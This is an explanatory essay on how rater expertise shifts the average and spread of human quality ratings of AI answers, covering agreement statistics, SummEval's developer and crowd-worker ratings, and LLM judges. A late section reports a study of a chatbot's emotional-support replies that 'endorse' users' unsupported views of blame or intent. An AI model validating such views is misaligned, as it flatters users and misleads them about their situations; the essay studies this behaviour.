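# How Rater Expertise Changes the Average and Spread of Human Quality Ratings of AI Answers

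## Who the raters are, and three meanings of spread

Human quality ratings are scores that people give to the output of AI systems, such as answers to questions, summaries or translations. Developers use these scores to compare systems, to train new ones, and to check whether an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score the outputs of language models) can replace human raters. The scores depend on the raters as well as the output. For example, a pharmacist may give a paragraph about drug doses a 2 while a layperson gives it a 5. Researchers study how the average score, and the spread of scores around it, change when raters have more expertise.

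Studies nearly always use some version of the same procedure. A rater reads the question or source text together with the output, then scores it on several criteria, using whole numbers from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Several raters score each output, and the researchers average their scores. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), for example, eight people scored each machine-written news summary for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. Researchers call these numbered scales Likert scales, and *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a survey that found them in 82 of 147 studies. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), by contrast, asked 31 clinicians for an overall verdict on a four-point scale with no midpoint, so that nobody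 could give a neutral verdict.

Published accounts often omit what a reader needs to compare two groups of raters. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a count in which 279 of 478 evaluations did not define the criterion and 311 did not report the exact question. In *CADS*, a review of research on summarizing dialogue, Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) similarly complain of missing guidelines and agreement figures. If two groups score differently and nobody knows what each was asked, the difference could come from the questions.

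### Who counts as an expert

Four kinds of people do most of the rating. A developer builds or researches the kind of system being tested. A domain expert has verified training or practice in the subject of the answer, such as a clinician rating medical advice. A crowd worker is paid per task on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific and usually has no relevant training. An ordinary user is someone who might want the answer. Crowd workers and ordinary users are both lay raters, but users have a stake in the answer that crowd workers may lack.

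Papers use "expert" for almost any of these raters except ordinary users. The experts in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) are professional copy-editors and writers with 15 to 30 years of experience. SummEval's are three people who had written about summarization, which makes them developers. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce language-modelling research, required at least two of three credentials: a doctorate or several publications, recent first-author papers at leading venues, or experience as a reviewer. Because the outputs are about machine learning, these raters are both developers and domain experts. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), on Russian-language models, selected experts for a combination of relevant education, professional practice and skill with language models. The three experts in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*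 (2025) are communication scholars who also co-wrote the paper.

Sometimes "expert" describes a person's role in the project more than their knowledge. *MENLO* (2025) collected ratings of how native-like AI responses sound in 47 languages. Its ordinary annotators came from an outside vendor and had to pass a fluency certification. Its "experts" had a half-hour language interview, received close and repeated training, and contributed to the guidelines. If such experts agree with one another more than the vendor's annotators do, their training is as plausible an explanation as a better sense of what sounds native.

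Expertise also comes in degrees. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) separates "near" experts from "deep" experts, whose specialty matches the question more closely. Near experts agreed with an LLM judge about whether an answer was relevant 43.3% of the time, and deep experts 54.7%. When shown the cases where they had disagreed with the judge, near experts deferred to it significantly more often than deep experts did. Dividing raters only into experts and non-experts can therefore hide a large difference among the experts.

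### Averages and the three spreads

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted. The standard deviation (SD) describes how far scores typically are from their mean. It is calculated by squaring each score's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by the number of scores minus one, and taking the square root. If everyone gives the same score, the SD is 0.

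These calculations assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which is not guaranteed. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, say that a mean of such ordered categories has no meaning and that researchers should report medians. Most researchers who study AI output still average ratings. The mean is defensible as a rough summary, but the possibly unequal steps are a reason not to conclude much from a difference of a tenth of a point.

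When several raters score several answers, "spread" can mean three things. Within-answer spread is how far apart different raters' scores for the same answer are. Between-answer spread is how far apart the average scores of different answers are, and it shows whether a group separates good answers from bad. Pooled spread is the spread of all the group's scores together, which mixes the other two. The three can differ widely, as in an invented example where three developers and three crowd workers each score the same two answers.

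| | Developers | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for answer A | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 3, 3 |
| Scores for answer B | 2, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Mean of all six scores | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Mean for A, mean for B | 5.00, 1.67 | 3.67, 3.00 |
| Within-answer SD for A, for B | 0, 0.58 | 1.15, 1.00 |
| Between-answer SD (SD of the two means) | 2.36 | 0.47 |
| Pooled SD | 1.86 | 1.03 |

The developers rate A 1.33 points higher than the workers do, and B 1.33 points lower. These differences cancel in the overall averages, so comparing only those averages would miss them.

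Now ask which group has the tighter scores. For each single answer, it is the developers. For all the scores together, it is the workers. The developers' pooled SD is large because they think A is excellent and B is poor: the squared distances from their overall mean add up to 17.33, and the difference between the two answers accounts for 16.67 of that. For the workers the total is 5.33, and the difference between the answers accounts for 0.67. Going by medians, the workers see no difference at all, since they give both answers a 3. "Experts have tighter distributions" is therefore ambiguous until someone names the spread. A histogram of all the scores a group gave shows only the pooled kind, from which nobody can tell whether the raters disagree or the answers differ. (With three raters per answer, a gap between two SDs may also be luck, which is what formal tests of spread are for.)

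A small within-answer spread doesn't prove skill either. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes centrality, a rater's preference for the middle of the scale. If three raters give every answer a 3, they agree perfectly, but their ratings provide no information about the answers.

### What goes into a single score

A simple equation helps to keep the possible causes apart:

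score = quality of the answer + the rater's severity + the rater's particular reaction to that answer + noise

Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than others do, whatever the answer, so in this equation a severe rater contributes a negative number and a lenient one a positive number. The particular reaction is a rater's response to this answer that other raters don't share, such as recognizing an error they miss or disliking a tone they don't mind. Noise is everything else, including slips and lapses of attention.

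Suppose the example lists the workers in the same order for both answers, so that the first worker gave A and B scores of 5 and 4, the second 3 and 2, and the third 3 and 3. The first worker is more lenient than the others. Differences in severity account for about 93% of the squared scatter of scores around each answer's average, and once these are removed, the scores are within a third of a point of what the equation predicts. A researcher who subtracted each worker's average would find that the seemingly chaotic scores are fairly consistent, with a slight preference for A.

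Psychometricians, who study measurement in tests and examinations, use a refined form of this equation, the many-facet Rasch model. It predicts the odds that a rater gives one score and not the score just below it:

log(odds of score k over score k − 1) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity − threshold for k

Severity carries a minus sign here, so harsher raters have higher values. The thresholds let the steps of the scale differ in size, which answers the objection about unequal steps. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also let the thresholds differ between raters to detect centrality, and applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries that 15 trained raters had made for OpenAI on a seven-point scale. They found some raters consistently lenient and others mostly severe. Among the AI systems, T5 had the highest raw average, which fell between those of the human-written summaries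 and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above T5, the other models and the human-written summaries. This new order is tentative because the rating model was fitted to each system separately, and the comparison holds only if those separate scales line up. Still, it shows how uneven severity could change a ranking when different people rate different answers.

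Answer quality, rater severity and the difficulty of the criterion leave a good deal of the variation in scores unexplained. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model of this family to SummEval's eight human raters, and its predictions were typically off by 0.89 points (root mean square) on the five-point scale. That error includes both raters' reactions to particular answers and noise, which can be separated only if the same person scores the same answer again. Most models also treat severity as constant across the things rated, an assumption that *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found some evidence against this assumption, since their estimates of one rater's severity varied with the system that had written the summary, though many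 of these estimates came from small samples.

The common explanations for why expert and lay ratings differ involve different terms of the equation. Noticing an error is a reaction to a particular answer. If every expert notices it, the average for that answer drops and the between-answer spread grows; if only one of three does, the within-answer spread grows instead. Shared training and discussion make raters' severities more similar, and can do the same for their reactions, as when one rater points out a fault to the others. A scale that stops at 5 hides part of the difference between raters who would both have gone higher. Careless clicking is noise and produces outliers, but an outlier may also come from the only rater who read the answer properly. Experts who disagree about what a good answer should do differ in their reactions, and paying closer attention won't remove that difference.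 Validity, the degree to which a rating measures the quality it is supposed to measure, concerns the quality term itself, since raters may all share the wrong standard.

### What agreement coefficients measure

Most papers report an agreement coefficient instead of these spreads. The most flexible is Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters and with missing scores. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, give the formula:

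α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement. For ordinary numerical scores, it is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same answer. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, which is the average squared difference between any two scores in the full set, regardless of answer. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. By convention, 0.80 is satisfactory and anything below 0.67 is poor.

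When every answer has the same number of ratings, Dₒ / Dₑ is the average squared within-answer SD divided by the squared pooled SD, so alpha compares two of the three spreads. In the example, alpha is 0.95 for the developers and −0.09 for the workers.

Cohen's kappa does a similar job for two raters who sort answers into categories. It takes the share of cases in which they agree, subtracts the share they would agree on by chance, and divides by the most that could remain: κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). Weighted versions penalize a large disagreement more than a small one. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is, roughly, the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. It has several forms, and Geijer and colleagues warn that a reported ICC is impossible to understand unless the authors state which one they used. The workers show why. An ICC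 that ignores steady differences in severity gives them 0.50, and one that counts such differences as disagreement gives about 0.13. (Two answers are far too few for a real ICC; Geijer and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 30 observations and three raters.)

All of these coefficients fall when the answers are about equally good. Suppose answer B had been nearly as good as A, and the developers had given it 5, 5, 4 instead of 2, 2, 1. They would disagree as much as before, since one of them is still one point lower on one answer. But the pooled spread would shrink until Dₑ equaled Dₒ, and alpha would drop from 0.95 to 0. Kappa behaves the same way. Suppose two raters agree on 92 answers out of 100. Kappa is 0.84 if each passes half the answers, but 0.16 if each passes 95, because they would then agree on about 90 by chance alone.

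Ratings of AI output often show high raw agreement but lower agreement on measures that correct for chance, such as alpha and kappa. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters marked whether a chatbot had referred to a relationship with the user. They agreed 95.57% of the time, but alpha was only 0.101 because the behaviour was so rare. In OpenAI's summarization data, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found identical scores for factual accuracy in 68.5% of double ratings but a weighted kappa of only 0.50, which they attributed to scores bunched at the top of the scale. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports an agreement rate of 0.827 and an alpha of 0.478 for the human judges of MT-Bench, a test set for chatbots, and treats the raw rate as the misleading figure.

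Which is misleading depends on the question. If the purpose is to rank answers, a low alpha is a fair warning, since the raters' scatter is as large as the differences they are supposed to detect. Geijer and colleagues call this property reliability and distinguish it from agreement, which they express in points on the scale. If the question is whether experts agree more closely than lay raters, comparing coefficients is not enough. A group can have a higher alpha because its members agree more about each answer or because they see larger differences between answers, and experts may well do both.

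The number of raters also matters. Deschepper and colleagues report a median kappa of 0.36 between pairs of clinicians and an ICC of 0.945 for the same yes-or-no judgments. They attribute the gap partly to the great majority of "yes" answers. A simpler explanation may be that some forms of the ICC describe the average of all the raters, which is far more reliable than one rater's judgment. If one clinician's reliability is 0.36, the standard formula gives the mean of 31 clinicians a reliability of 31 × 0.36 / (1 + 30 × 0.36), or 0.946. The results for the content questions also fit this explanation. Their ICC of 0.908 corresponds to 0.24 for a single clinician, and the multi-rater kappa for whether the content was correct was also 0.24. If this explanation is right, both figures are sound, and individual clinicians agreed rather little.

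A high agreement coefficient does not guarantee that the rating scale works. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness. On the question about violence, the models reached an alpha of 0.758, but the fitted thresholds between the response options were out of order, so a higher option did not reliably indicate more of what the question was meant to measure.

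## The same summaries rated by developers and by crowd workers

The most direct way to see how expertise affects ratings is to have experts and non-experts score the same outputs under the same instructions. Fabbri and colleagues did this in SummEval. Its summarization systems are long out of date, but researchers still test automatic judges against its ratings, as in *HypoEval* (2025), so any peculiarity of those ratings carries over into later work.

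SummEval's "experts" are developers, which is usual in this field. According to *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024), most studies of news summarization use "expert" to mean someone with experience in summarization or language processing. The raters didn't have to know anything about the subjects of the news articles. SummEval therefore compares people who know how summarizers tend to fail with people who probably don't.

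### The warning from 2010

Fabbri and colleagues brought in developers because an earlier experiment with crowd workers had gone badly. In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) paid Mechanical Turk workers to score machine summaries that expert judges had already scored for the Text Analysis Conference, where research groups submit their systems for evaluation. Each summary condensed ten news articles into 100 words, and the experts and the workers both used a scale from 1 to 10.

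The workers rated all eight systems higher for overall quality than the experts did, by 2.3 points on average. The workers' highest- and lowest-rated systems were also closer together, 1.3 points apart compared with 2.0 for the experts. Individual workers varied more in severity, with average scores ranging from 1.0 to 9.5, while the experts' averages ranged from 3.0 to 6.1. The average worker rated only about five summaries, so some of this spread is due to chance in which summaries each worker got. Differences between workers explained 44% of the variance in the workers' scores, and differences between systems explained 5%. For the experts, the figures were 28% and 13%.

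One of the eight systems copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Both groups gave it the highest marks for linguistic quality, which is reasonable, since a journalist wrote those sentences to be read in that order. But the workers also ranked it first for overall quality, while the experts ranked it sixth. Gillick and Liu concluded that the workers had trouble separating content from readability.

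The procedure may be partly to blame. To save time, Gillick and Liu showed the workers two reference summaries by experts and none of the ten articles. Earlier work had been more encouraging. Callison-Burch (2009) had workers judge machine translations that developers of translation systems had already judged, and *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022) cites the result as evidence that workers can agree with experts. A comparison in which both groups saw the same material was missing.

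### How SummEval collected its ratings

Fabbri and colleagues randomly picked 100 articles from a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories and obtained summaries of each from 16 systems, for a total of 1,600 summaries. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three developers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Coherence is whether the sentences form an organized whole. Consistency is whether the article supports everything in the summary. Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, and relevance is whether the summary includes only the important content.

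Both groups of raters used the same screen, which showed the article and a set of summaries in random order. Every set included the reference summary, made from the bullet points that the news site had published with the article, to give raters a common point of comparison. Each crowd worker had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more, lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, and earned about $12 an hour. Two of the three developers had written academic papers on summarization, and the third a senior thesis.

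The developers and crowd workers had the same articles, summaries, criteria and instructions, but only the developers went through a second round.

### Agreement before and after the second round

In the first round, before the developers saw one another's scores, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the workers and 0.41 for the developers. By this measure, the developers agreed slightly less than the workers did. Both values are well below the conventional minimum of 0.67.

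In the second round, Fabbri and colleagues told each developer to recheck any score that differed by more than 2 points from another developer's, provided that the other two scores were within 1 point of each other. For example, a developer who had given a 2 when the others gave a 5 and a 4 had to recheck that score. If scores were more than 2 points apart but no two were within 1 point of each other, all three developers rechecked theirs. With three raters and whole-number scores, this happens only when the scores are 5, 3 and 1.

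While rechecking, the developers could see each other's first-round scores. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge this could pull the revised scores toward the first-round average, and they encouraged the developers to stay critical and discuss contested cases. After the recheck, alpha was 0.71.

The rule sent back exactly the most scattered scores, since any three it sent back have a standard deviation (SD) of at least 1.53 and any three it left alone have one of 1.15 or less. Fabbri and colleagues plotted histograms of these within-answer SDs for the workers and for both developer rounds, and the developers' SDs were lower in the second round. The SDs would fall if the outlying score moved even partway toward the other two, whether or not those two were right. The developers still disagreed most on relevance and coherence.

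The like-for-like comparison is between agreement of 0.41 among the experts before they revised their ratings and 0.49 among the crowd workers. The experts' later figure of 0.71 does not show the effect of expertise alone, because discussion itself increases agreement and the workers had no chance to revise their ratings.

Even that comparison has a weakness, because bunched scores lower alpha, and the consistency and fluency scores that *HypoEval* plots are heavily bunched at 5. Fabbri and colleagues report one coefficient per group but no pooled spreads, so the published figures don't show which group's first-round scores were closer together in points on the scale.

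Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for every summary and found that the correlation between the two sets of averages was close to 0. Summaries with higher averages from the crowd workers did not tend to have higher averages from the developers.

Random clicking by the workers would explain this, but random clickers would not reach an alpha of 0.49. If one treats alpha as the reliability of a single rater, the average of five workers should have a reliability of about 0.83, and the average of three developers, after the second round, about 0.88. Two such averages of the same quality would correlate at about 0.85. The bunching at 5 could weaken the correlation for consistency and fluency, but it is a poor explanation for coherence and relevance, where the developers' scores varied a good deal. The workers seem to have agreed, moderately, about something other than what the developers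 were rating. Fabbri and colleagues don't say what that was. (A mix-up in matching the workers' scores to the summaries would produce the same pattern, though they report no sign of one.)

### Five summaries that both groups scored

Fabbri and colleagues print five summaries with both groups' average scores. Machines wrote the first three, which all describe the same guard slipping on a manhole cover at Buckingham Palace. The last two are reference summaries. In each cell below, the developers' average comes first and the workers' second.

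| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, well written | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Guard, with a false statement | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
| Guard, with repeated words | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |
| Footballer Radamel Falcao | 3.0 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 3.6 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 2.3 / 4.4 |
| Aircraft over the Baltic | 2.0 / 4.0 | 1.7 / 3.4 | 3.0 / 4.2 | 2.3 / 3.6 |

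The first summary is accurate and complete. All three developers gave it the top score on every criterion, while the crowd workers rated it slightly above the middle of the scale.

In the second summary, the pronouns are ambiguous and one sentence reads "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The developers scored it lower than the first for consistency and coherence but not much lower for fluency, since the sentences are grammatical. The crowd workers gave it nearly the same scores as the first, and slightly higher ones for relevance.

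The third summary is factually correct but contains the phrase "caught on camera camera camera" and mentions the dropped rifle twice in one sentence. The developers gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. Fabbri and colleagues write that the workers mistook the repetition for a factual problem. The scores hardly support this, because the workers also rated this summary lowest on fluency, and that score, 2.8, is the lowest of their twenty averages. They seem to have noticed the fault but reacted to it much more weakly than the developers did.

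The Falcao summary ends with an invitation to click for more Manchester United news. The workers gave it an average of 4.4 for relevance, their highest in the table, while the developers gave it 2.3. Fabbri and colleagues explain that many reference summaries contain links and teasers that are not in the article, and that their raters treated these as made-up content. An ordinary reader of a news site might ignore such a line without marking the summary down.

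The Baltic summary begins with "the incident" and never explains which incident. It consists of bullet points run together, as these reference summaries often do. The developers gave it 2.0 for coherence, and the crowd workers gave it 4.0.

The developers' scores average 3.44 across all twenty cells, and the workers' average 3.49. But the developers' cell averages range from 1.7 to 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1.31, while the workers' range from 2.8 to 4.4, with a standard deviation of 0.43. By the mean of the four criteria, the workers rated the Baltic summary highest of the five and the developers rated it lowest. The correlation between the two groups across the twenty cells is about −0.1.

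Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the contrast, so the size of the gap is not typical of all 1,600 summaries. An average also doesn't show the individual scores behind it. Five workers' scores may average 3.4 because all of them chose 3 or 4, or because some clicked carelessly and their scores at both ends of the scale pulled the average toward the middle.

### Scores that look alike across criteria

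The workers' scores also vary little from one criterion to the next. In the five examples, the gap between a summary's highest and lowest criterion averages 2.1 points for the developers and 0.8 for the workers. Psychologists call this a halo effect when a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. A worker who finds a summary "pretty good" might give it a 4 for coherence, then another 4 for consistency without checking the article.

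Fabbri and colleagues suggest this explanation because the workers' SD histograms, which show how much the workers disagreed, look much the same for all four criteria. This evidence is indirect, because similar amounts of disagreement can arise without any halo, for instance if people click at random. A better test is whether scores for different criteria rise and fall together.

Across Gillick and Liu's averages for the eight systems, the correlation between overall quality and linguistic quality is only 0.14 among the experts but 0.95 among the workers. The system that copied opening sentences strongly influences the experts' figure, and leaving it out changes the correlations to 0.50 and 0.98. Eight systems are a small sample, and overall quality should depend partly on language, but the workers' two sets of scores were still nearly interchangeable, unlike the experts'.

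A halo makes it less useful to ask about several criteria, because four scores then contain little more information than one. It can also raise agreement, since two workers who share a general impression of a summary will agree on all four criteria, including any that neither considered.

LLM judges can have the same problem in a more extreme form. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 scored coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single response. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. The paper suggests that the first score anchors the rest, because the model has its earlier scores in its context when it produces each new one.

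### Finding the unacceptable summaries

*LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the groups more fully than five examples can. The researchers, from the University of Maryland and Adobe, wanted to know whether crowd workers or LLM judges could replace developers in finding bad output. They call SummEval's experts "developers" and treat the experts' scores as correct. They count a summary as acceptable on a criterion if its average score is above 3, and as unacceptable otherwise.

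(They describe the dataset as having 1,600 articles and four workers per summary. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *Summarization Repository*, which documents the released ratings, give 100 articles, 1,600 summaries and five workers. If Li and colleagues really used only four of the five workers, the workers' averages would be slightly noisier than they needed to be.)

To measure how well the workers found the unacceptable summaries, Li and colleagues use F1, which combines two proportions. Take coherence. The developers found about 654 of the 1,600 summaries unacceptable. The workers rejected about 315, and about 145 of these were among the developers' 654. Precision is the share of the workers' rejections that the developers shared, 145 / 315 = 0.46. Recall is the share of the developers' rejections that the workers found, 145 / 654 = 0.22. F1 is then

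F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here is 0.30. It is 1 if the workers reject exactly the same summaries as the developers, and it is low if either proportion is low. A worker who rejected everything would have perfect recall but poor precision.

Li and colleagues report a higher F1 of 0.50 for the workers on coherence because they average this figure with the F1 for acceptable summaries, which is 0.69. Most of the summaries are acceptable, so a rater who approves most of them will usually be right. The table gives this averaged F1. Its "random" row, calculated from the shares in the first two rows, is the F1 expected from someone who rejected summaries at random as often as the workers did.

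| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable to developers | 40.9% | 9.6% | 7.1% | 21.1% |
| Unacceptable to workers | 19.7% | 21.4% | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Workers' precision on unacceptable summaries | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Workers' recall on unacceptable summaries | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Workers' F1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Random F1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
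| GPT-4's F1 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

So the workers did about as well as chance, which is worse than "0.5 out of 1" sounds and fits the near-zero correlation that Fabbri and colleagues found. The developers rejected 9.6% of all summaries as inconsistent with the article, but only 8% of those that the workers had rejected for the same reason.

The first two rows also show that which group was more severe depended on the criterion. The developers rejected twice as many summaries as the workers for coherence, and more for relevance, while the workers rejected more than twice as many for consistency and more than three times as many for fluency. Averaged over the four criteria, the rejection rates were 19.7% for the developers and 19.8% for the workers. The workers' rates also varied much less across the criteria, as one would expect from a halo effect.

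Several LLM judges came much closer to the developers' ratings than the workers did. Besides GPT-4, the best were LLaMA-3 70B, with F1 scores between 0.51 and 0.82, and Claude Sonnet, between 0.62 and 0.82. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current judges can do. GPT-4 still missed about half of the summaries that the developers found incoherent. Mistral 8x7B was worse than the workers on coherence and consistency, and its average over the four criteria was the same as theirs, so Li and colleagues are not quite right that using any LLM gives a better overall F1 than crowdsourcing.

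*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used SummEval in a similar way, with the workers' scores as the original labels and the developers' scores as the reference. The more confidently the LLMs disagreed with the workers, the more likely the LLMs were to be closer to the developers' scores. Such results suggest that the workers rated poorly, but that conclusion depends on the developers being right.

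The developers sometimes missed errors. Li and colleagues reviewed 1,156 cases by hand, mostly ones in which a single LLM had failed and a panel of three had succeeded. In 5% of the fluency examples, the developers had accepted summaries with spelling errors that the models had flagged. One summary of a Bayern Munich match said twice that the manager's underwear was showing and included the sentence "Porto beat 5-0 at the allianz arena on tuesday night", when Porto had lost. The developers gave it 4, 4 and 5 for fluency, and the crowd workers gave it similar scores, while three LLM judges each gave it a 1.

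It is less clear whether lower-case names should reduce a summary's fluency score. Many of the summaries contain them, and Li and colleagues count it as a mistake when an LLM judge lowers its fluency score for this. But the definition of fluency that Fabbri and colleagues adopted lists capitalization errors. Developers may overlook lower-case names because they know them as a by-product of how these systems process text. That could be one reason the workers gave so much lower fluency scores, and if so, the workers were following the definition more closely than the developers were.

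In at least one other case that Li and colleagues attribute to model error, the developers look wrong. The article was about the cyclist Bradley Wiggins, who hoped to win an eighth Olympic medal at the 2016 Games in Rio. The summary credited him with four golds, a silver and two bronzes at those Games, which had not yet taken place. Three LLM judges gave it 3, 2 and 2 for consistency, while every developer and every worker listed gave it a 5. The second round covered only disagreements, so it could not have caught the error if the developers all chose 5 at first. If one of them did start with a low score, the second round removed the only correct score among the developers.

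## Noticing errors: how knowledge moves both the average and the spread

The raters all gave the Bradley Wiggins summary a 5, most likely because none of them noticed the mistake. If one or two had noticed it, the average would have been lower and the scores further apart. A small model makes this relationship exact.

Suppose an answer is excellent except for one flaw. Raters who miss the flaw give the answer a 5, and raters who see it take off d points and give 5 − d. If p is the share of the group that sees the flaw, then

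mean = 5 − pd

SD = d√(p(1 − p))

The formula for the SD follows from the raters' distances to the mean. Raters who see the flaw score (1 − p)d below the mean, and raters who miss it score pd above. The average squared distance is p × (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) × p²d², which simplifies to p(1 − p)d², so the SD is d√(p(1 − p)).

The table shows the results for a flaw that lowers a rating by 3 points when the rater notices it. The last two columns also cover flawless answers, which every rater gives a 5. The gap is the average rating for a flawless answer minus the average for the flawed one. Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha for a large set of answers, half of them flawed, and equals p / (2 − p).

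| Share who see the flaw (p) | Mean | Within-answer SD | Gap to a flawless answer | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 2.7 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.47 | 1.8 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The spread is greatest when half the group notices the error. A little knowledge therefore makes a group's scores more scattered. If p, the share of raters who notice, rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the SD rises from 0.90 to 1.47, and it falls again only as the group learns more.

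Ratings from a group that notices almost nothing also cluster tightly, but around the wrong value. A group with p = 0.1 has the same within-answer SD as a group with p = 0.9, but its average is 2.4 points higher. Alpha and the gap to a flawless answer both distinguish the two groups, while the SD for this answer does not. The false impression of agreement is even stronger in small panels. With three raters and p = 0.1, all three miss the flaw 73% of the time (0.9³), which gives an SD of 0.

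Real raters also differ in how many points they take off. If the penalties given by raters who see the flaw have a mean of d and a standard deviation (SD) of s, the squared SD of the scores becomes p(1 − p)d² + ps². With d = 3 and s = 1, the SD is 1.31 for the group with p = 0.9 and 0.95 for the group with p = 0.1. The better-informed group's scores are now more spread out because more of its raters take off points, and they take off different amounts.

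Raters may also find fault with a sound answer. If a share f of them deducts the same d points for an imagined flaw, the gap between the average ratings of sound and flawed answers shrinks from pd to (p − f)d. The gap can therefore be small because raters miss real flaws or because they see flaws that aren't there.

### What lay raters noticed in emotional-support replies

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared lay raters with clinically trained ones. The raters read GPT-5.6's replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit, and looked for three kinds of behaviour. A reply soothes if it comforts the user, reframes if it offers another way to see the situation, and endorses if it agrees with the user's view of who is to blame or what somebody intended. "They clearly don't respect you" is an endorsement, since the model can't know this. Each kind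 covers three specific behaviours, and raters marked whether each one was present and, if so, how strong it was from 1 to 4.

Two experts from a university counselling program independently coded 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults, recruited through Prolific, each rated three replies to a single post, using a version of the form adapted for laypeople. Each reply had about three lay raters. Chi and colleagues counted a behaviour as truly present if both experts had marked it, and then checked how most of the lay raters had rated it.

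| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present according to the experts: lay majority agreed | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Absent according to the experts: lay majority agreed | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Agreement among lay raters (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between the experts (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The 60% rate for endorsing comes from 18 of 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. It also describes majorities, whereas p in the model describes individual raters. If three raters judge independently and each sees the behaviour with probability p, a majority sees it with probability 3p² − 2p³. This equals 0.60 when p is about 0.57, close to the point where the model predicts the most scatter. The lay raters also agreed least on endorsing.

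The second row of the table complicates Chi and colleagues' conclusion that lay raters have particular difficulty identifying endorsement. In cases where the experts had found no such behaviour, the lay majority reported soothing 41% of the time, reframing 20% and endorsing only 14%. Subtracting these false alarm rates from the first row leaves 45, 47 and 46 percentage points. By that measure, the lay raters separated presence from absence about equally well for all three behaviours, but were more reluctant to say that a reply endorsed something. The p of a group thus depends on how readily its members report a flaw as well as on whether they can see it. Clearer instructions might change how readily they report it, without any training in psychology.

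The experts' kappas are higher than the lay raters' ICCs in every column, but the two rows are not directly comparable because both the coefficients and the rating conditions differ. The kappas compare the same two experts across 60 replies, while the ICCs describe 94 lay raters who each saw three replies from a pool of 90. Any differences in severity among the lay raters therefore count as disagreement. For endorsing, the experts' kappa is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

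Experts don't always have a higher ICC than the lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated Japanese conversations between an AI counsellor and a simulated client. The ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four scales, slightly below the lay raters' values for soothing and reframing. It was 0.03 on a fifth scale, because the experts found the simulated clients compliant, which left little for that scale to measure.

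The lay ratings of endorsement did contain information, since their average agreed with the experts' average at a weighted kappa of 0.41, about as well as one expert agreed with the other. But averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so this doesn't show that a single layperson rates as well as an expert.

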